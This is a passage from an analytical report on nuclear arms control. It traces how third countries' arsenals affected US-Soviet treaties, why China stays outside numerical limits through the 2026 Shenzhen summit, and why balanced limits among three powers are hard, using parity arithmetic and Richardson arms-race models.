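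Moscow could also accept leaving out British and French forces because SALT left out many Soviet weapons, including several hundred medium-range missiles that could reach western Europe but not the United States. In their July 1970 conversation, Kissinger proposed excluding both these missiles and American aircraft based near the Soviet Union, and Dobrynin did not think this would be an insurmountable difficulty. The Vladivostok terms of 1974 again did not limit third countries' forces.

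The INF talks, which began in 1981, covered medium-range missiles, including the new Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads. The Soviet Union again claimed compensation for British and French forces. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had missiles, if the United States deployed none of its own new ones. That number was 162, made up of 64 British submarine missiles, 80 French submarine missiles and 18 French land-based missiles. Under this offer, 162 SS-20s would carry 486 warheads, while the United States would have no medium-range missiles in Europe.

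American negotiators answered that a treaty between two countries could not require one of them to compensate for weapons it did not control. Britain and France kept their missiles as a last resort for their own defence and had not promised to use them for West Germany, which the American missiles were supposed to help protect. Moscow replied that a missile does as much damage whether it is British or American. Each government had a reasonable case under its own definition of the opponent, and counting missiles could not settle which definition to use.

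In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately drafted a compromise on a walk near Geneva. It would have given each side 75 launchers in Europe, with no allowance for Britain or France. Both capitals rejected it. In January 1986 Gorbachev dropped the claim for compensation for British and French forces but still asked the two countries not to enlarge them. At the Reykjavik summit that October he gave up that condition too. The British and French arsenals were still as dangerous as before, and Britain was buying the American Trident missile, which would carry more warheads than its predecessor. But Gorbachev had decided that removing the American missiles in West Germany, which could strike the western Soviet Union in minutes, mattered more.

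One allied force did threaten to hold up the treaty at the end. West Germany owned 72 older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States kept the nuclear warheads. Moscow insisted on including them, but Washington refused to put another country's missiles into a two-party treaty. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle the missiles once the two powers had carried out the treaty, and they signed it without mentioning them.

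The demand for compensation was probably more than a bargaining tactic, even though Moscow dropped it when it wanted a treaty badly enough. Soviet governments had raised the point for 14 years, under several leaders, and Russia has raised it again since. Moscow probably did worry about the British and French missiles, though less than about the American ones.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

After the Cold War the United States again wanted a missile defence against small arsenals. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and American officials also worried about Iran and Iraq. The United States and Russia had already tried to adapt the ABM Treaty, agreeing in 1997 on a line between permitted defences against shorter-range missiles and prohibited defences against strategic ones. In 2000 Russia ratified START II on condition that the US Senate approve this agreement, but Senate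 approval proved impossible, as Santoro relates in the American chapter of Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues (2020), *Trilateral Arms Control?*.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September. In the notice, the United States said that "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It did not accuse Russia of anything. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

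Other countries' missiles were a real reason for the withdrawal, but Bush's advisers had also disliked the treaty on principle and thought it belonged to the Cold War. The United States wanted to defend the whole country and test new kinds of defence, both of which the treaty prohibited. It did not need more interceptors than the treaty permitted. By 2017 it had 44, fewer than half the allowed number.

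Moscow viewed this system with much the same suspicion as it had Sentinel. Santoro writes that Russian officials believed Washington was using North Korea and Iran as cover for seeking "absolute security", meaning the ability to prevail over Russia. When Vladimir Putin presented new weapons in March 2018, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, he described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

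### Russia, China and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned the United States and Russia, but no other country, from having an entire class of missile. Russia was the first to complain, with Putin saying in 2007 that it was hard to stay in the treaty while countries near Russia were acquiring such missiles. That October the two governments jointly invited all other countries to give up these missiles too, but no other nuclear state accepted.

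The United States announced in 2014 that Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729 and said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 480 kilometres and accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. NATO governments supported the American finding. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw, and it left on 2 August.

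The United States had meanwhile come to resent China's missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Those missiles could reach American bases in Japan and Guam, and the treaty barred the United States from stationing comparable ones on land in Asia.

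Accounts of the withdrawal differ over which reason counted for more. Rusten and Melamed (2023), in *The Three-Competitor Future*, an article for the Arms Control Association, say that the United States left in response to Russia's violation. Santoro, in Kühn and colleagues, notes that Washington has insisted that China was a key driver of the decision. Russia's violation was the legal basis for leaving and the reason that NATO allies could support. China better explains why the Trump administration wanted to leave the treaty instead of continuing to press Russia to comply. Sixteen days after the treaty expired, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that it would have prohibited. The defense secretary, Mark Esper, had already said that he wanted to put such missiles in Asia, and in 2024 the US Army took a launcher for them to the Philippines.

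Neither reason alone had been enough to make the United States leave the treaty. It had stayed in for years while China built up its missiles, and for more than four years after it accused Russia of cheating. The final factor was an administration that was sceptical of arms control in general. Still, a violation is easier to forgive when the treaty is otherwise useful, and China's missiles had made this one less useful to Washington.

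### Did it work only because the two arsenals were so large?

Rusten and Melamed explain that American planners treated China as a "lesser included case", assuming that forces sufficient to deter Russia would also deter China. According to an essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, this was possible because the two superpowers had more than 20,000 weapons each, while no other state had more than a few hundred.

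The size of China's stockpile relative to the American one shows how far this has changed. The figures below are for military stockpiles and exclude retired warheads. The American figures for 1985 and 2009 come from declassified government records, and the 2023 row comes from Rusten and Melamed. The Chinese figures are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | China | China as a share of the US stockpile |
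|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about 23,400 | about 240 | 1% |
| 2009 | 5,113 | about 240 | 5% |
| 2023 | 3,708 | about 400 | 11% |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | 620 | 17% |

China's stockpile stayed about the same size but rose from 1 to 5 per cent of the American one, because the United States was cutting its own. (Analysts once credited China with over 400 warheads in the mid-1980s, which would make the figure for that time almost 2 per cent.) Since 2009 most of the change has come from China. If the United States still had 23,400 warheads, China's 620 would be less than 3 per cent of that number. China's deployed force is still very small, with 34 warheads to the American 1,770, or about 2 per cent.

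So large arsenals did make outsiders easier to ignore, but they cannot be the whole explanation. New START set its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2010 without any provision for other states, when the American stockpile was less than a quarter of its 1985 size. Outsiders also caused problems when the gap was widest. In 1967, when the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads, the United States announced a missile defence against China, which had no long-range missiles. In 1986 the Soviet Union had some 40,000 warheads, against perhaps 650 British and French ones, and was only then giving up its objection to them.

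The effect of outside states also depended on which weapons a treaty limited. A government with thousands of strategic warheads can overlook a few hundred in another country. The INF Treaty left its two members with no medium-range ground-launched missiles, so any that China built gave it an advantage in that category. The ABM Treaty kept missile defences so small that even North Korea's first few missiles became an argument against it. Both treaties were more vulnerable to outside states' weapons than the warhead limits were, and the United States left both while those limits were still in force or under negotiation.

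The Hudson essay suggests that low limits may be destabilising because they make it easier for other countries to catch up, and that the United States, Russia and China might discourage India, Pakistan and others by building up to perhaps 6,000 deployed warheads each. China would need almost ten times its present stockpile to reach that level. Large American and Soviet arsenals did not stop Britain, France and China from building their own forces while the superpowers' were growing.

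Rusten and Melamed argue that a state does not need to match its rivals' combined arsenals, because deterrence depends on being able to retaliate. They find it implausible that even a joint Russian and Chinese first strike could prevent a massive American retaliation. In 2023 they judged that 1,550 deployed warheads would be enough to deter both countries until at least 2035, provided that Russia stayed near parity and China did not exceed the Pentagon's earlier projection of about 1,500 warheads.

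## Why has China stayed outside numerical limits?

Chinese governments have never ruled out joining nuclear limits, but since 1982 they have insisted that the two largest nuclear powers cut their arsenals first. The depth of the cuts they ask for has changed more than once.

### The price of joining

On 11 June 1982 the Chinese foreign minister, Huang Hua, presented a disarmament plan at a special session of the UN General Assembly. Under the plan, if the United States and the Soviet Union each halved its nuclear arsenal and permanently stopped testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, China would do the same. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* describes this as China's first concrete package of disarmament proposals.

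China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recalls that other delegations received the proposals well, and China may have made them largely to win those delegations over. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the session, described Beijing as highly sceptical of disarmament talks and predicted that it would use the session to set itself apart from the superpowers and court developing countries. China risked little by making an offer on these terms, since neither superpower was about to stop improving its weapons.

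The figure of 50 per cent became awkward later in the 1980s, when Washington and Moscow set out to halve their strategic forces in the negotiations that led to START I. Chinese diplomats stopped using it and asked instead for "drastic" reductions, a term with no agreed meaning. The American stockpile is now 84 per cent smaller than in 1985, and Russia's is almost 90 per cent smaller than the Soviet one of 1986. China can say that the two countries never met its original terms, because they are still modernising their weapons, but they met the only numerical part of those terms long ago.

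China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, stated the current version of China's position in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (Shen, 2026). He called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, which would "create conditions" for other nuclear states to join. He gave no figure and did not promise that China would join once the conditions existed.

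### Vienna, 2020

In June 2020, American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss what should follow New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. The Trump administration had invited China, which declined. The American delegation set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph of them.

Two weeks later Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States came down to its level, but added that "we know that that's not going to happen" (Associated Press, 2020). Fu was asking for equality, which required a much larger cut than the halving China had asked for in 1982. By CNN's count (2020), the United States would have had to eliminate more than 4,500 warheads to match the 320 or so that SIPRI then credited to China.

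Fu also accused Washington of wanting a pretext to leave New START and gain "a free hand in seeking military superiority", according to China Daily (2020). American officials welcomed his apparent willingness to talk, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Nothing came of this, and by the autumn the administration was discussing a one-year freeze on warheads with Russia alone. In early 2021, President Biden and Putin extended New START for five years without China.

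Some specialists thought China was wasting an opportunity. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said China should consider joining a three-way treaty if the treaty counted whole arsenals instead of deployed warheads. Such a treaty would show the commitment to disarmament that China expects from the United States and Russia. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that by declining to talk, China had given up a chance to lead on arms control and explain its comparatively restrained nuclear policy. Both views appear in the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*.

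Under Li's counting rule, the treaty would cover the large American reserve, which New START did not count. It would also require China to declare its stored warheads, which are nearly all it has.

### One meeting in 2023

American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for what Beijing called "consultations" on arms control. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war by miscalculation, but the meeting reportedly achieved little, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments have held no such meeting since, though in 2026 their officials talked quietly on the margins of larger gatherings about American allegations that China has tested nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association reports.

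American and Soviet leaders often kept arms control apart from their other quarrels, as Nixon did over Vietnam in 1972, but China withholds talks when it objects to American conduct elsewhere. Ariga, in *Who Wants Stability*, an article for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, suggests a reason for the difference. Beijing's idea of strategic stability appears to rest on the overall state of its relations with Washington rather than on a fixed military formula. If so, Beijing was still talking about strategic stability when it raised arms sales to Taiwan.

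In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government expressed interest in reducing nuclear risks, but its main proposal was that all five recognised nuclear powers adopt China's own policy of no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Shen repeated the proposal in Geneva the following February, saying that nuclear disarmament was "not a mere game of numbers" and that the five could negotiate a binding treaty if the United States doubted such promises.

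The proposed no-first-use pledge would require little change from China, which already has that policy. The United States would give up more, since it protects its allies partly by threatening to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war. Critics add that nobody could enforce the pledge, because a state that intends to break it can have the same missiles on the same alert as one that intends to keep it. Still, the pledge would address the circumstances in which governments plan to use nuclear weapons, which a cap on warheads does not.

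### What is the build-up for?

China's reasons for refusing limits are hard to separate from its reasons for building more warheads. By American estimates, its stockpile has tripled since 2020, from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads. SIPRI's estimate for 2020 was higher, and measured from that figure the stockpile has not quite doubled. China would have to add about 76 warheads a year, close to its average since 2023, to reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon projects by the end of 2030.

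Launchers have increased too. China had 35 to 40 intercontinental missiles around 2010. *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle* (Luchina, 2025), an article by a researcher at a Moscow institute, puts the number that can reach the continental United States at about 135. In 2021 analysts found more than 100 new missile silos under construction, and the count has since risen to about 350.

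Most accounts start with survivability. For decades China kept a small force and relied on an enemy's doubt about whether a first strike would destroy all of it. Luchina points out that China could not be sure of being able to retaliate either. Suppose China has 40 missiles that can reach the United States and a surprise attack destroys 90% of them. With the 44 interceptors it had in 2017, the United States could fire 11 at each of the remaining four. If China has 400 missiles, an attack that destroys the same share leaves 40, and there is barely one interceptor for each. Destroying 350 silos with two warheads each would also use up 700 of the attacker's warheads, almost half the number New START allowed.

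Chinese officials give this kind of reason themselves. In a May 2025 joint statement, reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), China and Russia objected to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a multilayer missile defence with interceptors in space. They also objected to "left-of-launch" weapons, which would destroy missiles before they take off. Luchina adds accurate conventional missiles, such as those the United States has taken to the Philippines. Because China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, American planners might think they could use these missiles against Chinese nuclear forces without provoking a nuclear reply.

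Missile defense does not fully explain the timing of China's buildup. China's stockpile had not begun its rapid growth by 2009, seven years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025, more than three years after analysts discovered China's new missile silos, so it cannot be why China started building, though it may be a reason to continue.

In a 2025 study of Chinese expert writing and the forces China has built, Fiona Cunningham, a US-based scholar of Chinese strategy, tries to explain the delay. *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), an annotated bibliography for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises the study. Cunningham agrees that American weapons for attacking nuclear forces have long driven Chinese modernisation. Until recently, China responded by improving its ability to retaliate, without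 seeking a large or varied arsenal. It now seems to have changed its view of what it needs to deter the United States. Cunningham finds little evidence that China wants to compete as the superpowers did in the Cold War, but she finds a gap between what Chinese nuclear experts say is necessary and what China is building. That could mean that Beijing has become less disciplined about which weapons it develops, or that it has aims beyond retaliation.

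Status may be one such aim. In 2012 Xi Jinping told officers of China's missile force that the force supported the country's position as a great power. The United States accepted in 1972 that it was vulnerable to Soviet missiles, but it has never said the same about China's. Luchina thinks China may be building up partly to gain that acknowledgment, which would not require equal numbers. Ariga likewise thinks Beijing is watching above all for a sign that Washington will accept mutual vulnerability, and that Golden Dome suggests it will not.

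Another possible aim is to deter the United States from defending Taiwan. An American president might be more cautious about defending the island if neither an American first strike nor missile defence could prevent a Chinese nuclear attack on American cities. Luchina takes this argument from an American congressional commission. It is plausible, but what a larger arsenal would let China do is weak evidence of why China built one. Shen says only that modernisation is meant to protect China's security and global strategic stability.

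There is little outside evidence about the lack of discipline that Cunningham suspects. However, Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar whose work Peczeli and colleagues also summarise, recommends that Beijing create a mechanism for its agencies to decide arms control policy together. His recommendation suggests that the soldiers who order missiles and the diplomats who explain them are not working from one plan.

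American officials say less about China's motives. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, describes China's nuclear expansion as rapid and opaque. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary responsible for arms control, argues that American planners must prepare for the worst while they know so little about China's intentions and capabilities. Ariga argues that China, still the weaker power, uses secrecy to make itself harder to constrain before it closes the gap, because Washington isn't sure how large the Chinese force is or will become.

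These explanations have different consequences for arms control. If China mainly wants to be sure it can retaliate, it should be willing to accept a ceiling once enough of its missiles would survive an attack, and American restraint on missile defence would lower the number it needs. If it wants recognition, that would be even easier to provide, since Washington could grant it with a statement, though this would somewhat reduce its allies' confidence. If it wants leverage over Taiwan, it would be reluctant to accept any limit that weakened its position there. And if nobody in Beijing has decided how many warheads are enough, Chinese negotiators have no number to bargain over. Survivability has the best support, from Chinese statements and from the kind of forces China has built, but it does not by itself explain why the arsenal grew so late and so fast.

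### From the end of New START to Shenzhen

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Fakti (2026), a Bulgarian news site, he also required the United States to take no steps that upset the balance of deterrence, in particular by building up missile defences. Trump called the idea "good" but never formally accepted it. Accepting would probably have started an argument about Golden Dome, his planned missile defence system.

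According to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, the two main obstacles to prolonging the treaty were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small.

On 6 February 2026, the day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that American and Russian officials, meeting in Abu Dhabi about Ukraine, had agreed that arms talks should start quickly. Its spokesman dismissed a report that the two sides might informally observe the limits for six months, saying that any extension would have to be formal. Rubio wrote that an arrangement that ignored China's build-up, "which Russia is supporting", would leave the United States and its allies less safe. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official,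 told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that an era of "unilateral restraint" by the United States was over, the Los Angeles Times reported. The treaty had set identical limits for both countries, but DiNanno objected that it left out China entirely, along with Russia's shorter-range and newest weapons.

Russia ruled out a further agreement on strategic weapons unless it took account of the British and French arsenals, reviving a demand that Gorbachev had dropped in 1986. An American delegation met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day. A senior State Department official told Reuters that the United States had also talked separately with Britain and France, the other two recognised nuclear powers. On 23 February, Shen told the Conference on Disarmament that asking China to join three-way talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic".

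In May Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Days later Xi and Putin jointly warned about Golden Dome (South China Morning Post, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat to stability*) and criticised Washington for letting New START lapse (Gulf Today, *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit*, 2026). In the same declaration, Putin said that Russia respected China's position on three-way talks (*Putin and Xi Jinping adopt joint statement on deepening relations*, 2026). Russia was therefore insisting on including two American allies with 515 stockpiled warheads between them, while supporting the absence of its own partner, China, which had 620.

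Presidents Xi, Trump and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump had said he wanted to discuss "denuclearization". The Chinese government described the subject as "promoting strategic stability in major-power relations", according to *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (Zhang, 2026), published the day before the meeting. Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, thought the leaders could not settle warhead numbers in a day but could agree on principles and instruct their experts to begin negotiating.

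They promised less than that in their joint declaration, which affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and committed them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date, named no negotiators and did not mention limits on arsenals. Xi had urged the other two to set up mechanisms for preventing and managing crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, but the declaration did not establish any. Putin acknowledged afterwards that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that working-level officials would continue to coordinate. Trump added that he and Xi had agreed on the value of guardrails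 for artificial intelligence.

The sentence about nuclear war was also an old one. Reagan and Gorbachev used it in 1985, and the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association notes that the five also said in 2022 that they wished to make progress on disarmament, and that the three presidents left this out.

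China did take one new step by agreeing to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia as a group of three. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article, defends the summit for this reason, arguing that a channel with no date set is better than having none, as was the case in February. That is a fair point, but the three countries already had a channel in the long-running P5 talks.

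A second possible change was that Xi, in remarks Chinese state media released before the meeting, did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control. He did call for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, which he described as a "Sword of Damocles". He had used the same words at the United Nations in 2017, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

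Little can be inferred from this, because Shen had stated the demand in full nine months earlier and a summit host has reasons to avoid reproaching his guests. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" Trump was paraphrasing, and it is unclear whether any Chinese official has made a formal offer. If the figure is accurate, China still wants American cuts first but is asking for less than it did in 2020. A reduction of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now.

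The dialogue had not led to negotiations when Kimball wrote in the December issue of the association's journal. A week after the summit, The Straits Times' *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* observed that all three countries were still upgrading and expanding their arsenals. The Eurasia Review article proposes the G20 summit in Miami in December as a test, since the three governments could name their negotiators there.

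### Three parties or unequal ones?

China's refusal has more to do with the difference in arsenal sizes than with the number of parties. It has been just as unwilling to limit its arsenal in talks with the United States alone, and their 2023 meeting did not get as far as discussing limits. Shen mainly objects to comparing arsenals of such different sizes, and that objection would apply equally to a two-party treaty.

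The Soviet Union also refused limits when it was behind. In 1964, President Johnson publicly proposed that the two countries freeze their strategic missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles, and Moscow turned the idea down. It entered the SALT negotiations after it had nearly caught up. Inequality was enough to prevent agreement on the freeze, even though only two countries were involved.

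Britain and France have also been reluctant to enter talks outside the P5 process, even though they are American allies and do not share China's suspicion of American motives. The European Council on Foreign Relations says this is mainly because their arsenals are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Both countries have announced increases in their arsenals. President Emmanuel Macron disclosed the French plan in March 2026, a month after New START expired, as part of a policy to offer other European states more protection. European governments also have their own reason to be wary, because Washington might make concessions over Ukraine to get an arms deal with Moscow. The council still thinks Britain and France could join measures such as advance notice of missile launches without giving up much, and that this might help bring China in.

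A third power matters more for whether anyone can remove the inequality. With two powers, the stronger one can decide by itself to accept the weaker one's terms, but the United States could cut its arsenal towards China's level only if Russia did so too. Russia shows no interest in using its own treaty to limit China. Luchina explains that Moscow and Beijing trust each other enough to see no need for arms control between them, so neither has much reason to bring the other into talks with Washington. Russia even gains something from China's build-up, because the United States, its main rival, has to worry about it.

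China might still refuse numerical limits even if it caught up. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. A common ceiling at that level would give China formal equality with the United States and Russia without requiring it to make cuts, but Beijing has not proposed one. If the other two insisted on checking, China would have to reveal more about its forces, and Ariga expects it to see such openness as a concession. Wu gives an older reason, which is that China's arms control tradition has favoured secrecy and put military development ahead of reassuring rivals. He argues that China needs to stop seeing arms control chiefly as a means of restraining it, and that Washington could help by limiting its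 own strategic weapons.

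## Why is a balanced limit harder to set among three than between two?

When two rivals negotiate, equal limits are an obvious outcome, and New START set them for the United States and Russia. Brookings argues that equal ceilings have no "stable resting point" among three powers. The United States could not accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, while Russia and China would not accept a combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. Brookings does not work through the numbers, but doing so suggests that the difficulty comes less from the number of parties than from what each thinks it needs.

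### Parity among three

Suppose that states A and B each want at least as many warheads as the other. Any equal level satisfies both, whether it is 1,550 each or 500 each. A third state, C, makes no difference if each is content to equal the others one by one. But a state that fears the other two might act together may want at least as many warheads as both of them combined. If all three want this, a limit has to meet three conditions:

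- A ≥ B + C
- B ≥ A + C
- C ≥ A + B

Three states that each want an arsenal at least as large as the other two combined could agree on complete disarmament but not on any limit above it. Adding the three conditions together counts each arsenal once on the left-hand side and twice on the right. The total of all three arsenals, S, must therefore satisfy S ≥ 2S, which is possible only if S is zero.

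More modest aims can also make agreement impossible. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, Russia wants only to match the United States, and China wants 600 warheads and no more. If Russia has 1,550, the United States wants 2,150. Russia then wants 2,150 too, which raises the American figure to 2,750, and every further round adds another 600 even though China stays at 600. The United States and Russia can settle on a number only if China gives up all its warheads or one of the two gives up its aim.

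### Enough to retaliate

Limits become possible if each state wants only a second-strike capability. In a hypothetical example, each state wants 200 warheads per rival to survive a joint attack by both. Forty per cent of its warheads are on submarines that no enemy can find, and the attack destroys the rest.

| | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads that must survive | 200 | 400 |
| Lowest ceiling that leaves enough | 500 | 1,000 |
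| The same, if each rival can shoot down 100 warheads | 750 | 1,500 |
| The same, without missile defences, if only 20 per cent survive | 1,000 | 2,000 |

When each state has two rivals and no missile defences, a common ceiling of 1,000 warheads satisfies all three states, even though each faces 2,000. Any higher ceiling also satisfies them. Adding the third state doubles the lowest acceptable ceiling, but an acceptable ceiling still exists.

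This holds only if the submarines would survive no matter how many warheads the attackers have. *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* is a pair of papers for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, by Weaver on American forces and Woolf on arms control. Weaver thinks a joint Russian and Chinese attack would add little to the danger at present, because Russia and China will each be able to hit alone everything that anyone can now target. He makes an exception for a breakthrough in finding submarines. An enemy that knew roughly where a submarine was could bombard the whole area, and with more warheads it could cover more ocean. The number of warheads a state needed would then depend again on its rivals' combined total.

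### How many warheads does the United States need?

American specialists disagree about whether deterring two large nuclear powers takes more warheads than deterring one. According to the foreword to the Atlantic Council papers, Weaver concludes that the United States may need more deployed warheads than the 1,550 New START allows. But he adds in a footnote that none of his aims would probably require it to match the combined Russian and Chinese total. A three-way limit is impossible only if a country insists on matching the other two combined, so even Weaver's case for a larger force does not rule one out.

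Weaver's case rests partly on targeting. If deterring Moscow and Beijing requires being able to destroy many of their nuclear weapons, the planned American force is clearly too small, because China has added so many targets. He leaves open whether deterrence requires this, and would ask the intelligence agencies. He also suggests two other reasons for targeting a rival's weapons: making American threats of escalation more believable, and limiting the damage if deterrence fails.

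The rest of Weaver's case concerns wars that start without nuclear weapons. If the United States were fighting Russia in Europe, China might take the opportunity to attack in Asia, or Russia and China might attack together. Weaver would prefer the United States and its allies to have conventional forces strong enough for both wars. If they will not pay for such forces, he would rely more on nuclear weapons in Asia, where an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan would be an exposed target. He also wants attack submarines to carry a nuclear cruise missile for limited use in either region. The number of warheads Washington wants therefore depends in part on what its allies spend on ships, aircraft and ammunition.

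Rusten and Melamed accepted 1,550 deployed warheads because they asked only whether the United States could still retaliate. Most of the disagreement is about the purpose of the weapons rather than their number. Adding 700 warheads, two for each new Chinese silo, would raise 1,550 to 2,250. Russia would probably want as many, and China would have more reason to fear a first strike and to build more weapons. A requirement based on targeting the enemy's silos rises whenever the enemy builds more of them, and a requirement for parity rises in much the same way. A requirement based on retaliation changes far less. That makes it easier to combine with arms control, but it does little to address Weaver's worry about a second regional war.

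### Counting Russia and China together

If Russia and China would fight on the same side in a war, the three powers form two sides and parity becomes possible again, at least in theory. Brookings describes Russia and China as strategically aligned and adds the British and French forces to the American ones. The totals below combine the 2026 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues.

| | United States, Britain and France | Russia and China |
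|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 2,170 | 1,830 |
| Military stockpile | 4,215 | 5,020 |

The western states are ahead in deployed warheads, and Russia and China are ahead in stockpiles. Each side could therefore propose the way of counting that favored it, as Washington and Moscow did over medium-range missiles in 1982. Each side would also have to divide its ceiling among its members. If Russia and China were allowed 1,550 warheads between them and China took 600, Russia would keep 950 and lose the equality with the United States that it has had in treaties since 1991.

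Neither country has shown any interest in such an arrangement, and their alignment might not last as long as a treaty. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, finds that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Its three cases are ancient, from the successors of Alexander the Great to sixth-century China, so they are a weak guide to states that can destroy one another within an hour. But the finding fits the present alignment and suggests that the partners might change if another power became the strongest. A limit designed for two blocs would then leave one of the former partners with a fraction of its two opponents' weapons.

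### Richardson's arms race

The sums so far compare fixed numbers. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and Quaker who began writing on war around the time of the First World War, modelled how two rivals' armaments change over time. As set out in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a university lecture, three things determine how fast a state arms: its rival's armaments, the burden of its own, and its grievances. For a state with armaments x facing a rival with armaments y, the rate of change is

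dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a measures the restraint that comes from cost and fatigue, and g stands for grievance. The rival has an equation of the same form. If the two states are alike, their armaments settle at a steady level when a is greater than k; otherwise, each side's increases provoke larger ones from the other.

A third state with armaments z adds another threat to react to:

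dx/dt = k(y + z) − ax + g

When three states each have armaments x, each feels a push of 2kx from its two rivals and a restraint of ax, where k is the strength of reaction and a the strength of restraint, so stability requires a to be greater than 2k. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) write in *A critique of the Richardson equations* that three equal states, like two, are stable whenever restraint exceeds reaction, but their own equations require restraint to exceed twice the reaction.

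Suppose k = 1, a = 1.5 and each state has an invented grievance of 50. If two states each hold armaments of x, each changes its armaments at a rate of 50 − 0.5x, so both stop at 100. With three states the rate is 50 + 0.5x, which never falls to zero. At 100 each, all three would be adding armaments at a rate of 100 a year, and the rate would keep rising. Adding the third state turns a stable rivalry into a race, even though no state has become more hostile or less careful with money.

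Alliances change this result. Richardson assumed that allies stop reacting to each other's weapons. If two of the three states in the example are allies, the race ends with 500 units for each ally and 700 for the state that faces them both. These levels are still far above the 100 each that two states would have had, and the single state has fewer units than its opponents combined. Diehl, a political scientist, calls Richardson's assumption unwarranted, since allies such as Greece and Turkey can also be rivals. The example is stable only while a is above about 1.41k, and its margin above that threshold would soon disappear if Russia and China kept reacting to each other even slightly.

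### Do nuclear powers behave this way?

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. He reduced four states to two sides, with France and Russia on one and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and he estimated that reaction exceeded restraint by 0.73 a year. The data lay almost on a straight line, but there were only four points.

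Beckmann and colleagues later compared the equations with data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. An important prediction failed, and they concluded that the model was of limited use for describing how conflicts escalate. Ron Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that nobody can test the model without adding an interpretation, because Richardson did not specify exactly what the equations refer to. For nuclear weapons, a researcher might measure spending, launchers or warheads and get different answers.

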